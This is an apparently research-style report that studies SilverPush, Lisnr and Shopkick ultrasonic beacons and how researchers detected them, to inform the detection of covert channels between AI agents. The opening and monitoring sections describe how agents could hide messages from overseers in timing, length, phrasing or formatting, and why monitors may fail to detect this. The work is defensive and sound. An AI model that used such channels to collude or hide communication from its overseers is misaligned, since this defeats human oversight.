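# Lessons from ultrasonic tracking beacons for detecting covert channels between AI agents

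## What covert channels and side channels are

A covert channel is a way to deliberately pass information through something not meant to carry it, without the knowledge of whoever oversees the system. The roughly fifty-year-old idea comes from computer security, and most textbook examples involve programs that share a machine. A more domestic example comes from advertising. In the mid-2010s several companies, most notoriously SilverPush, developed ultrasonic beacons, which are short identifying codes played as sound too high for most adults to hear, usually between 18 and 20 kHz. Phone apps listened for the codes through the microphone so the companies could learn what the phones' owners watched and where they went. Security researchers discovered the practice and built detectors and filters, and the US Federal Trade Commission warned app developers.

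Ultrasonic tracking beacons are a form of hidden signalling between devices that people once found and curbed. This report examines what they teach about hidden signalling between AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools, messages or speech with limited human direction. Agents choose their words, lay out their text and decide when to send it, and any of these choices could carry a second message that the operator never sees. Whether the methods that worked on beacons would work on agents depends partly on whether the two kinds of signalling are the same kind of thing, and the terms in the literature are defined too loosely to settle that.

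### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the situation that the vocabulary comes from. A customer runs a program, the "service", that somebody else owns, and must give it data to work on. Access controls can keep the service away from everything else on the machine, but they can't stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson pointed out that such a leak is unusually hard to notice because, unlike a wrong answer, it generally leaves the customer with no evidence. Confining a program means running it so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

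Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones, such as the service writing a file into its owner's directory. The service could also encode data in the bill, since its owner must get a copy. Or it could vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, and a second program running at the same time could detect the pattern in the machine's changing performance. Lampson called files and the like storage channels, and the bill a legitimate channel. He kept the name "covert channels" for the last kind, those "not intended for information transfer at all". He added that however small the service's effect on the machine's performance, a suitable code will get the information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though it may take a very long time.

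The term "covert channel" has since widened. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a retrospective from the research institute SRI International, Millen reports that people now count storage channels as covert channels too, and use "information hiding" for forbidden information carried inside a permitted message. Covert channels in this sense let parties who may not communicate at all pass a few bits at a time through a shared resource, while information hiding occurs between parties who may talk, but only about certain subjects. AI agents are mostly in the second situation, because an operator who sets two agents to work together wants them to exchange messages. A hidden signal between them therefore most resembles Lampson's example of the bill, not the busy disk. From here on, this report uses "covert channel" in the broad sense that covers both situations.

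In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *covert channel* involves two cooperating entities that violate the system's security policy without exceeding their own access rights. Because the sender is allowed to take each step, permission checks do not detect the violation.

### Side channels, steganography and air gaps

A side channel is an unintended leak, such as timing or noise, from which an observer can infer information. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) distinguishes covert channels from side channels by the sender's role: the sender is malicious, like the receiver, in a covert-channel attack, but is the victim in a side-channel attack. In an early side-channel attack in 1956, British intelligence bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. The clicks made as the clerk entered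 the day's settings each morning revealed enough of them for the listeners to break the cipher. Modern counterparts listed in NIST's entry *side channel* include a program's running time, its memory use and the power the hardware draws.

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking carrier so that nobody notices it. The carrier is the ordinary sound, message or event in which the hidden signal travels. NIST's entry *steganography* also emphasises hiding the communication itself, whereas encryption hides only its content, so a censor can still see an encrypted letter and refuse to deliver it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard illustration, from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which prisoners arrange an escape under a warden's watch. The prisoners hide their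 messages so that they can escape, and most hidden messages likewise serve some further purpose. A working channel therefore needs a receiver, which is the device, app or agent that picks up the hidden signal and acts on it.

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from every outside network. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, where data moves between them only when a person carries a disk across. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, surveys how malicious software could still signal across such a gap by sound, light, heat or electromagnetic emission. Because an air-gapped computer has no approved connections, any data that leaves it without a person carrying it is suspect. The operator of a team of agents lacks this advantage, because the agents are meant to send each other data.

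### Three tests and three cases

A channel is covert if the signal is deliberate, there is a receiver for it, and the overseer is unaware of it. Related channels fail at least one of these conditions.

*Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2017) describes beacons in television adverts. The advertiser embeds a code in the soundtrack, and an app on the viewer's phone listens for it in the background. This is a covert channel because the signal is deliberate, the app receives it, and the overseer is unaware of it. The overseer here is the phone's owner, who gave the app access to the microphone but doesn't know that it is tracking what she watches. Without the app, the tone would only be an attempt at a covert channel, because nothing would receive it.

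The third answer can change while the technology stays the same, and a simple yes or no can hide partial awareness. Shopkick, a shopping app, used beacons from loudspeakers at shop entrances to reward people for walking in. People who installed it for the rewards presumably knew that it registered their visits, but as Arp and colleagues note, they could not tell when the microphone was on or what the app sent to the company's servers.

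Server fan noise, by contrast, is a side channel. When a server works harder, it draws more power and heats up, so its fans spin faster and louder. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed that a malicious tenant in a shared data centre could use a few microphones to estimate when its neighbours' power demand was high, then raise its own demand to overload the shared supply. In their experiments, the attacker detected 54% of the moments when such an attack could have worked, and 48% of its alarms were correct. The attacker listens without the neighbours' knowledge, but nobody chose to send anything, so the first test fails.

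Karimi and Arab (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, trained a small neural network on recordings of server noise to sort power use into four levels. It was right 97% of the time in a quiet laboratory and 85% of the time in a data centre with air conditioning running. Both figures probably overstate the network's accuracy, since the test samples came at random from the same six-hour recordings as the training samples.

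The same physical channel can be a side channel or a covert channel, depending on what the adversary controls. *Seeds of SEED* (2021), a paper on processor design, describes channels that a system's designers never intended as "incidental". Such a channel serves as a side channel when an adversary only watches the output, and as a covert channel when the adversary also controls the input. For example, *Fansmitter* (2016) demonstrated that malicious software can turn a computer's fan into a covert channel by varying its speed so that a nearby phone picks up passwords or encryption keys from the noise. A recording of the noise may not be enough to tell whether a fan is serving as a side channel or a covert channel.

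Suppose two agents manage a warehouse and report stock levels to each other in dense abbreviations that no outsider could read. The operator approved the format because it is short. The signal is deliberate and has a receiver, but the channel is not covert because the overseer knows about it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) would call it overt, meaning that it is provided for an openly specified purpose. An approved channel can still carry a covert one. In an example from the same text, Alice rings Bob at midnight and hangs up as soon as he answers, which they have agreed means he should leave the front door open. The telephone was approved for conversation, but they used it to send a prearranged signal. Similarly, the warehouse format was approved for reporting stock, so if the agents also arranged the abbreviations to pass on a customer's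 password, they would create a covert channel inside the approved one.

The first test, intent, is harder to apply to agents. An investigator can read a beacon's code to see what it is for, but a language model's outputs come with no comparable record of their purpose. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strange wording from the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding. Behaviour will often be the best available substitute for direct evidence of intent, for instance whether the pattern changes with the information to be passed and whether another agent acts on it.

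Published work uses these terms inconsistently. Arp and colleagues call beacons "side channels" throughout, although advertisers send them on purpose, while Guri calls deliberate ultrasonic leaks "covert channels". Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, classifies channels by where the data is hidden. Data hidden in a message's content is covert, while data hidden in its timing or size is a side channel, even when a compromised agent picks the timing to leak a secret. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats side channels as a special case of covert ones. By the three tests, deliberate ultrasonic and timing signals that the overseer does not know about are covert channels, and this report calls them that even where the cited work uses another term.

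### Capacity

A channel can exist and still hardly matter. Its capacity is how much information it can carry, in bits per symbol, per message or per second. The usual measure is the mutual information between what the sender put in and what the receiver got out. If $s$ is the bit sent and $r$ the bit recovered,

$$I=\sum_{s} P(s)\sum_{r} P(r\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{P(r\mid s)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the sender sends $s$, $P(r)$ is the probability that the receiver reads $r$ overall, and $P(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it reads $r$ when the sender has sent $s$. The fraction compares the last two. If what the receiver reads has nothing to do with what the sender sent, they are equal, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the channel carries nothing. Strictly, capacity is the largest value that $I$ can take over all the ways the sender might mix its symbols.

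Suppose that the sender chooses between two equally likely signals and that errors are symmetric, so that a 0 turns into a 1 as often as a 1 into a 0. An even mix is then the sender's best, and if the receiver is right with probability $p$ the formula reduces to

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A receiver that is always right gets 1 bit per signal. One that is right 50% of the time gets none, since it might as well toss a coin. At 75% the answer is about 0.19 bits, much less than the half a bit one might guess from 75% being midway between chance and certainty. (A receiver that is always wrong also gets a full bit, because it can reverse every answer.)

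Lampson warned that small amounts add up. In Millen's example, a channel carrying even one bit per second would leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes. At 0.19 bits per message, two agents would need at least 2,700 messages to move the same key. They might send that many in an afternoon or a month, so judging the risk from capacity per message requires knowing how often they write. Official limits on covert channels have therefore used bits per second.

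A sender that colludes with the receiver can leak more information than an accidental sender because it can pick the signals that are easiest to read. For this reason, *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, treats the covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth. *Your Processor Leaks Information* notes that a mechanism's capacity as a covert channel is an upper bound on what it can leak by accident, so closing the covert channel also closes the side channel.

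Measured capacity needs more caution. Metere runs fifteen working encoders against a defence, tries to recover the hidden bits, and computes the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. The calculation includes a correction for small samples, in which lucky guesses would otherwise count as information. A result of zero means that those encoders and decoders failed, but a better pair might succeed.

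### What a monitor sees, and what it can do

A monitor is a person or program that watches what agents send and do in order to find misbehaviour. It normally has the messages between agents, the tool calls with their arguments, and the time and size of each. Some agents also send images or audio. The monitor usually has no readable account of why an agent wrote what it did. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) examines how much a monitor in this position can certify, from the messages it observes, about whether an agent's private information shaped them.

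That record has ample capacity for a second message. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, forbids them to send raw data but lists four channels that remain: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether an agent makes a call at all, and which of several equally acceptable phrasings or orderings it chooses.

An operator can try to detect any of these channels, block it or limit its capacity. Detecting a channel means establishing that someone is using it. The channel stays open until someone acts on the finding, and a detector can wrongly flag innocent cases. The share of innocent cases it flags is its false positive rate. Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cites a construction by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir in which, under cryptographic assumptions, no computationally feasible test can tell covert conversations from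 honest ones, even if the auditor knows the agents' private contexts.

Blocking a channel does not require detecting that anyone is using it. In Lampson's version, which he called masking, the customer determines everything that the service feeds into a channel. He admitted that letting the customer write the bill sounds absurd, but observed that purchase orders work that way. For agents, the natural place to do this is an outbound filter, which is software that can alter, delay or block everything an agent sends. Such a filter can strip invisible characters from every message, removing any information encoded in them.

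Some channels are hard to block. As Metere says, an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it, and a filter that removed that choice would also make the agent useless. Operators can still limit a channel's capacity, which Lampson offered as the cheaper option for a customer who can tolerate some leakage and which *AgenticOS* adopts as its stated aim. The US government's guide to covert channel analysis, one of the security manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*, lists auditing the use of covert channels as a separate task, since an operator may limit a channel without ever learning whether anyone used it. Millen recalls one of the simplest limits, an adjustable setting that added a few milliseconds to every system call. Raising the delay could reduce the leak as far as the operator wanted, but it also slowed all legitimate work on the machine.

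## How ultrasonic advertising beacons worked and where they were found

SilverPush, an Indian company, never published the specifications of its beacons. Most of what outsiders know about them, and about the very similar sounds used by two other companies, Shopkick and Lisnr, comes from researchers who reverse-engineered the apps. The main sources are the work of Arp and colleagues and a separate paper, *On the Privacy and Security of the Ultrasound Ecosystem*, by Mavroudis, Hao and colleagues (2017).

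### One beacon, from advert to advertiser

An advertiser, such as a supermarket chain, gave its advert to the tracking company. The company created a code for that campaign and sent the advert and the code to a television station or website. The code was supposed to play whenever the advert did.

Arp and colleagues found that a SilverPush code consisted of five letters, played one at a time, each as a tone with its own frequency between 18 and 20 kHz. To catch errors, the software rejected any code that repeated a letter or lacked an A. If the order of the letters counts, those rules leave about 1.5 million usable codes out of nearly 12 million, so each beacon carried between 20 and 21 bits. That is enough to identify a campaign and not much else, but the beacon only had to identify the campaign because the company's server held the other information.

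The receiver was an ordinary phone app into which the developer had built a software library from SilverPush. Mavroudis and colleagues examined one such app, a Hindi-language app called History GK. It checked for beacons every 20 seconds. It also launched when the phone started, so it resumed listening after a restart even if the owner never opened it. When it picked up a valid code, it sent the code and an identifier for the phone to SilverPush's server. If the phone was offline, the app stored the report and sent it later.

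The code was valuable because the server could already link the phone to its owner. The first time the app ran, it sent SilverPush the owner's phone number, location and Google account address, along with the handset's IMEI, a number that identifies it to mobile networks. The server could then add each advert to the owner's profile, which advertisers could use to choose what to show her or how much to bid for her attention. The app sent all of this data unencrypted, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read it.

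The phone owner's only clue was the app's request to use the microphone. Android had no separate permission for ultrasound, so the request looked the same as a voice recorder's. Owners could opt out only by deleting the app. SilverPush was more open with advertisers than with the people it tracked. Security Affairs, a news site, quoted the company's description of millions of phones "constantly listening" for its beacons.

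### Lisnr and Shopkick

Like SilverPush, Lisnr encoded information as a sequence of near-ultrasonic tones and had apps that listened in the background. But Lisnr's customers were festivals and sports teams, whose apps used the tones to deliver welcome messages, vouchers and other material to people at the venue.

Arp and colleagues judged that Lisnr's users were aware of the listening, and in one passage wrote that users had to start it manually. But Mavroudis and colleagues reported that the Lisnr apps they studied periodically turned on the microphone by themselves, since nobody keeps an app open for an entire match. Only some of the apps let users switch this off. A typical user probably knew roughly what the app was for, but not when it was listening.

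Shopkick gave its users more control than Lisnr did. To earn points for entering a shop, a shopper had to tell the app to start listening, and it listened for only a few seconds to save the battery. The complaint that users could not tell when the microphone was on therefore applies less to Shopkick. The tone identified the shop and the position inside it. The app sent this and the shopper's details to Shopkick's server, which credited her account.

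Mavroudis and colleagues point out that starting the app by hand was practical only because shoppers earned something for doing it. Television viewers gained nothing from telling SilverPush what they were watching, and few would have opened an app to do so. SilverPush's business therefore more or less depended on listening without viewers asking it to.

A Shopkick user who understood the tones still might not have understood what happened to the data. In *An Introduction to Ultrasound Security Research*, a 2019 paper from the security firm NCC Group, Smye quotes part of Shopkick's privacy policy and notes that it allowed the company to combine a user's data with information from other platforms.

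The three companies used similar methods and the same narrow band, so someone trying to detect covert channels could not tell from a tone alone whether the phone's owner had agreed to it. An investigator also had to find out what the receiving app did and what the company had told its users.

### Why the companies chose near-ultrasound

Phones, televisions and shop loudspeakers can produce and pick up sound between 18 and 20 kHz, although their makers did not design them to send data that way. Manufacturers build audio equipment for the range of human hearing, which nominally extends to 20 kHz, but hearing deteriorates with age, and people over 30 often hear nothing above 18 kHz. That leaves a narrow band that ordinary equipment can handle and most adults can't hear. Smye reproduces measurements in which phone microphones lose sensitivity above about 14 kHz but still work up to about 24 kHz.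 Very low sounds would also be inaudible, but small speakers can't produce them.

Mastercard's *Will ultrasonic payments take contactless to the next level* describes how Lisnr's co-founder got the idea of using ultrasound while watching parents search for coupons at checkouts. The equipment was already in place, since most shoppers carried a microphone and most shops had speakers. Bluetooth beacons, the obvious alternative, required a dedicated transmitter.

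Ultrasound also doesn't pass through walls, so a phone that picks up a tone must be near the speaker. Google used this property in its Chromecast television device, which could play a four-digit code as ultrasound so that a visitor's phone could connect without joining the home's wireless network.

Arp and colleagues give two reasons why a tracking company might prefer beacons to recognising an advert's audible soundtrack, as the app Shazam does with songs. Matching a soundtrack requires analysing the full range of frequencies, which would quickly drain the battery of a phone that did it all day, whereas checking for a few known tones takes little computation. A beacon can also carry information that the soundtrack doesn't contain, such as which station broadcast the advert.

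The main disadvantage is low speed. Some vendors advertised a thousand bits per second or more, but Smye found that error correction and other overheads made the real rate much lower. One commercial system, Chirp, transmitted about 16 bits per second. That is slow for almost any normal use, but it could still send the 512-bit encryption key from Millen's example in about half a minute.

Arp and colleagues tested whether the signals were inaudible to people and usable by phones. They hid beacons in videos containing speech, music or silence and played the videos through a television's loudspeakers at an ordinary volume, with the listeners and devices about two metres away.

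Twenty people aged 20 to 54 watched ten minutes of video and noted down every beacon they noticed. The researchers had told them to expect beacons and used 18 kHz, the easiest frequency in the band to hear. Nobody could spot the beacons reliably. Of two listeners aged 23 and 27, one found 17 of the 26 beacons, the best result in the test, and the other found 6. Six people reported oddities in the sound, but few of these were beacons. When the researchers played the loudest beacons without background sound, everyone heard them. The video's sound had been masking the tones, an effect that music compression also uses. Viewers at home, with no warning, would presumably notice even less, although the test included no children or teenagers, who tend to hear high frequencies best.

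The three Android phones and two tablets the team tested did better, each detecting at least 60% of the beacons. On average, they detected nearly all beacons whose amplitude was a little over half that of the programme's sound. Performance varied with the hardware, with a Fairphone less reliable near 18 kHz and one of the tablets less reliable at 20 kHz.

A 60% detection rate is good enough for tracking, because an advertiser can repeat the code. If misses were independent, a phone would detect at least one of three repetitions 94% of the time. But they may not be independent, since a microphone that responds poorly to a frequency will do so every time.

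### Where researchers found beacons

Arp and colleagues also looked for beacons and receiving apps outside the laboratory. They ran several searches:

| Where they looked | Extent of the search | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Android apps submitted to VirusTotal in one week of December 2015 | 1,320,822 apps | 39 with SilverPush code, 2 with Lisnr, 1 with Shopkick |
| Apps on VirusTotal with "SilverPush" in a virus label, to January 2017 | 244 apps | 234 with working SilverPush code |
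| Shops in two European cities | 35 shops | Shopkick signals in 4 |
| Television streams from seven countries | 140 hours from 38 channels | No beacons |
| The 500 most popular websites globally, in India and in the Philippines | Three lists of 500 | No beacons |

VirusTotal checks files that people submit against many antivirus programs. The 39 matches amount to about one app in 34,000, but the submitted apps are not a representative sample of the apps on people's phones. Two of the matching apps had between one and five million downloads each, and the Philippine apps of McDonald's and Krispy Kreme had between 100,000 and 500,000 each. All 39 came from India or the Philippines.

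The team also found Lisnr beacons in online recordings of events where Lisnr had taken part. For SilverPush, they found many receivers but no transmitter. According to a March 2016 letter from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), SilverPush had told the agency that no television programming aimed at American households contained its beacons. That would not explain why the team found none in India and the Philippines, which they also searched, but compression could have removed beacons from the streams (see the next section). On this evidence, SilverPush had placed its listening software on a great many phones, but nobody outside the company had shown that SilverPush was using the software on television viewers at any scale.

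Several people have treated the two app counts as a trend. Arp and colleagues themselves added that only six such apps were known in April 2015, and concluded that the number was "constantly growing". Morris (2017) wrote in a Fortune article, *Millions of Android Devices Could Be Secretly Spying on Users, Researchers Claim*, that SilverPush's use had grown from 39 apps to 234. Two years later, Smye acknowledged that the current level of use was unknown, but thought it had likely increased given the earlier trend.

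The counts of 39 and 234 don't show growth, because they came from different searches. For the first, the researchers scanned the code of everything submitted in a single week. For the second, they looked up apps that antivirus companies had already labelled as SilverPush, then removed ten false positives. The same label search might also have found more than 39 if run in December 2015. Labelled files can accumulate, since an old version of an app may remain on VirusTotal long after its developer has removed the tracking code. Antivirus companies also probably had more reason to create the label after the press began covering SilverPush in November 2015. To measure growth, the researchers would have needed to repeat one of the searches later.

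Mavroudis and colleagues, by contrast, identified a few dozen apps with SilverPush's framework and found fewer in later searches. They suggested that public criticism had pushed developers to remove the code, and that SilverPush's reported withdrawal from the American market had also contributed. Smye adds that Google removed apps containing the code from its store.

This evidence is thin as well. Mavroudis and colleagues did not publish the numbers behind the decline, and on their project page, *Privacy and Security Aspects of the Ultrasound Ecosystem*, they acknowledge that they made no large-scale measurements. But they did look for the same thing more than once, so the evidence for a decline is somewhat better than the evidence for growth. The findings needn't conflict, because the number of files known to have contained SilverPush's code can keep rising while the number of apps in the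 store that still contain it falls. SilverPush's founder, Hitesh Chawla, disputed the findings of Arp and colleagues when they came out, according to Morris, who was relaying an interview with the news site Ars Technica.

### What a beacon could reveal, and who could forge one

Advertisers wanted to link people's devices and track their locations, as well as record what they watched. If two devices repeatedly pick up the same beacons, they probably belong to the same person, so a company can connect her phone to her tablet, or her work phone to her private one. If her phone picks up a beacon in a shop or clinic, the company can tell she was there, even though satellite positioning works badly indoors. If several people's phones pick up the same beacon at the same time, the company also learns who was near whom.

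Beacons could identify someone who was browsing anonymously. Mavroudis and colleagues demonstrated this on a consenting member of their team, who visited a test page using Tor, a network that conceals where a web user is connecting from. The page played a beacon through the laptop's speakers. A phone on the same desk, running History GK, picked it up and sent its usual report, from which the team could recover the user's location, phone number and Google account. Tor worked as intended, but it could not stop the phone from picking up the sound. The team intercepted the outgoing report to avoid interfering with SilverPush's servers. A real attacker would need some other way to get the tracking company's data, such as a court order, and the target would need to have a device running a listening app within earshot.

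In all these cases the beacon carried very little. A code of about 20 bits became sensitive because the app attached a name and a location to it and sent the result over the internet. Anyone who judged the risk by the capacity of the sound alone would have badly underestimated it.

The companies' apps could not tell a genuine beacon from a copy. Shopkick used its tones to check that shoppers were in a shop, but soon after it introduced them, users began uploading collections of recordings that other people could play at home to collect points for shops they had not visited. The rewards were small. By the app's final years, a shop visit earned ten points, worth about four cents at the exchange rate that Vandagriff's *Shopkick Shut Down* gives for most rewards.

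Shopkick tried to catch the cheating by comparing each claimed visit with other information, such as the phone's GPS position, but Mavroudis and colleagues say this had limited success. They also showed how a stranger could use forged tones against someone else. In a simulated advertising system, they replayed a campaign's beacon near a phone until the system classified its owner as interested in the product and sent her the advert they had chosen. Someone with a speaker in a busy café could have corrupted the profiles of every customer who had a listening app.

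Adding a proof of origin to each beacon would have helped, but having so few bits and frequent transmission errors made this difficult. Lisnr now advertises encrypted tones. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a tone or forging a new one, but alone it does not stop them from recording a valid tone and replaying it. The receiver also needs a way to recognise an old copy, such as a time stamp inside the encrypted message.

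### What became of the three companies

SilverPush said that it had left the ad-tracking business after the FTC's warnings to app developers in 2016. MediaNews4U's *SilverPush launches Mirrors* (2018) describes the product the company introduced that November, which used AI to detect the context of online videos and match adverts to it. This kind of matching doesn't require a microphone in the viewer's home. In February 2026 the company, now styled Silverpush, was calling itself a "contextual intelligence company" and promoting research on YouTube advertising.

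Shopkick's app kept working until March 26, 2026. Trax, a retail technology company, had bought Shopkick in June 2019, for about $150 million according to a source who spoke to CTech. Trax's *Shopkick Launches My Shopkick* (2025) announced a redesigned app in December 2025, with AI selecting deals for each user. Hip2Save's *Heads Up! Shopkick Has Gone Out of Business* reported that customers and employees got no warning of the shutdown, and users lost their saved points. The app rewarded users for walking into shops until near the end, though by then it may have confirmed visits using something other than sound.

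Lisnr is still in business and has moved towards payments and identity checks. Biometric Update's *Lisnr, Clear partner for ultrasonic age verification through digital identity in retail* reported in January 2023 that shops would be able to use Lisnr's tones to check customers' ages, and that the technology could also track customers' devices from up to 200 feet away. In November 2025 Lisnr forecast that apps using its technology would reach more than 20 million daily public transport riders and another 20 million digital wallet users by the end of the year. The forecast counts people who have the apps, whether or not anyone is tracking them.

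In the same announcement, Lisnr said that it would work with Satsuma.ai, which connects AI shopping agents to retailers' systems. Lisnr establishes who and where a customer is, and Satsuma.ai's system then recommends products and arranges the order. A commuter might get a product suggestion from a nearby shop through her transit app and pay for the item before leaving the train. The companies advertise this use of sound openly, but a customer would still need to understand that her transit app was passing on her location.

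Other companies are entering the market. Datavault AI acquired the trademark "Inaudible Tones" in July 2025 and planned to exhibit its acoustic technology at the CES trade show in January 2026. The technology's intended uses include sports and live entertainment.

Companies were therefore still using ultrasonic signals in 2025 and 2026, including to locate customers. It is much less clear whether any app still listens secretly for codes in adverts, as SilverPush's did. The app counts by Arp and colleagues end in January 2017, and a company doing this today would have good reason to keep it secret.

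## How the beacons were detected and blocked

Arp and colleagues built two detectors, one for the beacons' sound and one for the software that listened for it. The sound detector could find a beacon in a format nobody had seen before, but it needed a recording made while the beacon was playing. The software detector could scan more than a million apps at any time, but only for code resembling samples the team already had.

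### Searching for the sound

Most everyday sound has little energy above 18 kHz, so Arp and colleagues assumed that a beacon would show up as excess energy in that band, whatever code it carried. To recognise an excess, they needed a model of normal sound, and they planned a separate one for each kind of recording because a pop song differs from the noise of a shopping centre. For music, they analysed how energy was distributed in more than 1,500 songs from various genres, using a Fourier transform, which separates a sound into its component frequencies.

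To check a new recording, the detector removes everything below 18 kHz and measures the energy in what remains. It reports a signal if the energy in any part of the band exceeds a threshold the team chose in advance. A recording containing a Lisnr beacon was visibly different from the songs on a graph.

The team wanted few enough false positives to check each one by hand, but they did not publish a false positive rate. They scanned 140 hours of television and detected no beacons, which suggests false alarms were rare. However, some of those recordings contained nothing above 18 kHz, so they could hardly have triggered a false alarm.

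A threshold works well against a pure tone, which concentrates its energy at one frequency, but poorly against a signal spread thinly over the band. If a sender divided the same energy evenly among a hundred slices of the band, each slice would contain a hundredth of it, which might be too little to detect. Arp and colleagues acknowledged that their detector would have missed such signals.

The researchers found no sign that SilverPush spread its signals across frequencies, and the design of its apps makes this unlikely. The listening code was built to detect one tone at a time and discarded any stretch of sound in which it found more than one letter. The researchers might have missed a spread signal, but the apps they took apart could not have decoded one.

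### Searching for the software

No program can work out, for every possible app, whether the app contains a particular algorithm, so Arp and colleagues instead searched for fragments of listening code that they already knew.

The researchers started with 21 SilverPush apps that Kevin Finisterre had collected in a public repository. They picked out by hand the code these apps relied on to listen for beacons, including the Goertzel algorithm, which measures the strength of a single chosen frequency. They did the same for Lisnr, using four sample apps, and for several versions of Shopkick's app.

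The detector breaks each of these pieces into overlapping two-byte sequences and keeps only those that occur in every known version, which discards whatever varies from app to app. To scan an unfamiliar app, it slides a 100-byte window over the app's code. Each window contains 99 two-byte sequences, and if enough of them match the ones it kept, the detector flags the app. The match doesn't have to be perfect, so the detector can tolerate small changes to the code.

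In the scan of 1.3 million apps, the team checked all 39 SilverPush matches by hand and confirmed every one, so the scan raised no false alarms for SilverPush. Nobody knows how many SilverPush apps it missed, because there was no complete list to compare with.

Of the 244 candidates the team found by antivirus label, 10 (about 4%) were false positives that contained text related to SilverPush but no working listening code. The team identified these with its own tools, which would probably have missed a well-disguised listener in any of the ten.

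*Bat in the Mobile* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, reported the same label search in July 2016, with 230 candidates, 7 of them false. The confirmed total therefore rose by only 5% in six months, from 223 to 234. These two counts are a better guide to growth than the 39 and 234 because they came from the same kind of search.

The software detector's main weakness is disguised code. A developer can scramble an app's code so that it does the same thing but no longer resembles the samples. SilverPush, Lisnr and Shopkick had not done this in the samples the team examined, so the team could take them apart quickly. Code can also change for ordinary reasons. One SilverPush app, apparently an older one, used a Fourier transform instead of the Goertzel algorithm.

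Arp and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a company would keep rewriting its code to evade their detector, since they could update it each time. This is plausible for an advertising company whose library is built into other companies' apps, because it would have to persuade all of them to install every new version. It is less plausible for an adversary with a few receivers and a strong reason to hide them.

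An alternative is to run each app and watch what it does. TaintDroid, for example, tracks sensitive data through a running app and can reveal a leak even if the code is unreadable. But running an app takes far longer than scanning its code, which matters with more than a million apps to check.

### The silent television recordings

The sound detector found no beacons on television, and Arp and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether to read this as a positive or a negative result. One reason was that compression formats such as MP3 and AAC save space by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to hear, such as beacons.

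A digital recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. The team's television streams were sampled at 40 to 48 kHz, in principle enough for the whole beacon band. Yet several streams contained nothing above 18 kHz, and a typical signal received through DVB-T, a standard for over-the-air digital television, stopped at 17 kHz. Since the sampling rate wasn't the limit, the researchers concluded that compression had most probably removed the higher frequencies.

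Researchers tested whether ultrasonic beacons survive compression by adding high-frequency tones to a music track and converting it to MP3. A file at 320 kilobits per second kept frequencies up to 20 kHz, but one at the common rate of 128 kilobits per second lost the ultrasonic tones. They also uploaded videos with beacons to YouTube, which re-encodes all uploads. Stereo sound at the highest quality kept frequencies only up to 18.5 kHz, while mono sound kept the whole band from 18 to 20 kHz. An advertiser who wanted to use the full range of beacons on YouTube at the time therefore had to upload the soundtrack in mono.

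A recording without a beacon therefore did not prove that the advertiser had supplied the advert without one. But a beacon can only track viewers if it reaches their phones, and if the broadcast itself had lost everything above 17 kHz, there was nothing for the phones to pick up. The internet streams are harder to interpret, because viewers with cable or satellite television may have received better sound than the researchers did.

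The team may also have recorded at the wrong times, since they had no information about when or where SilverPush's beacons were broadcast. Their coverage was thinnest in India, one of the two countries where the large scan had found SilverPush's apps. They recorded only 15 hours of television there across ten channels, or 90 minutes per channel.

Suppose that each of those ten channels broadcast one advert with a beacon every day, at a random time. A 90-minute recording would have about a 6% chance of catching it, and ten such recordings together would have a 48% chance of catching at least one. If only one of the channels carried the campaign, the chance would fall to about 6%. These estimates hold only if compression left the beacon intact.

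Arp and colleagues argued that their detector was unlikely to have overlooked SilverPush's beacons, because it had found the very similar beacons of Lisnr and Shopkick. This is good evidence that the detector worked, but little evidence that they checked the right broadcasts. They knew what kind of shop or event to check for Shopkick and Lisnr, but had no similar information for SilverPush.

Researchers found no SilverPush beacons by searching for the sound, but they did find the receivers by searching for the software. Much of the difference comes from how long each kind of evidence lasts. A beacon is gone after a few seconds, and an advertiser can limit a campaign to one city for one week. The receiver has to be on people's phones before the advert plays, and copies remain in app stores and antivirus collections, where researchers can examine them months later.

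However, the software search also depended on Finisterre's 21 apps, without which the team would have had no fragments to look for. A receiver alone does not show that anyone ever sent a signal.

### Filtering the sound and restricting the microphone

A small device could jam beacons by emitting ultrasonic noise all day, without having to detect them. Mavroudis and colleagues rejected this because it would add to noise pollution and people would have to carry the jammer everywhere. *MOSQUITO* (2018), which describes ultrasonic signalling between two air-gapped computers, also calls jammers hard to deploy because of the noise they generate. *SmartAttack* (2025), which examines smartwatches as receivers for signals from air-gapped computers, adds that the long-term effects of continuous jamming are uncertain and might cause regulatory problems.

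Arp and colleagues considered removing the high frequencies at the source, for instance inside the television. This would be simple and effective, but an ordinary viewer can't modify a television, and a shopper can't control a shop's loudspeakers. They concluded that practical defences belonged on the phone, since a beacon is harmless if nothing is secretly listening for it.

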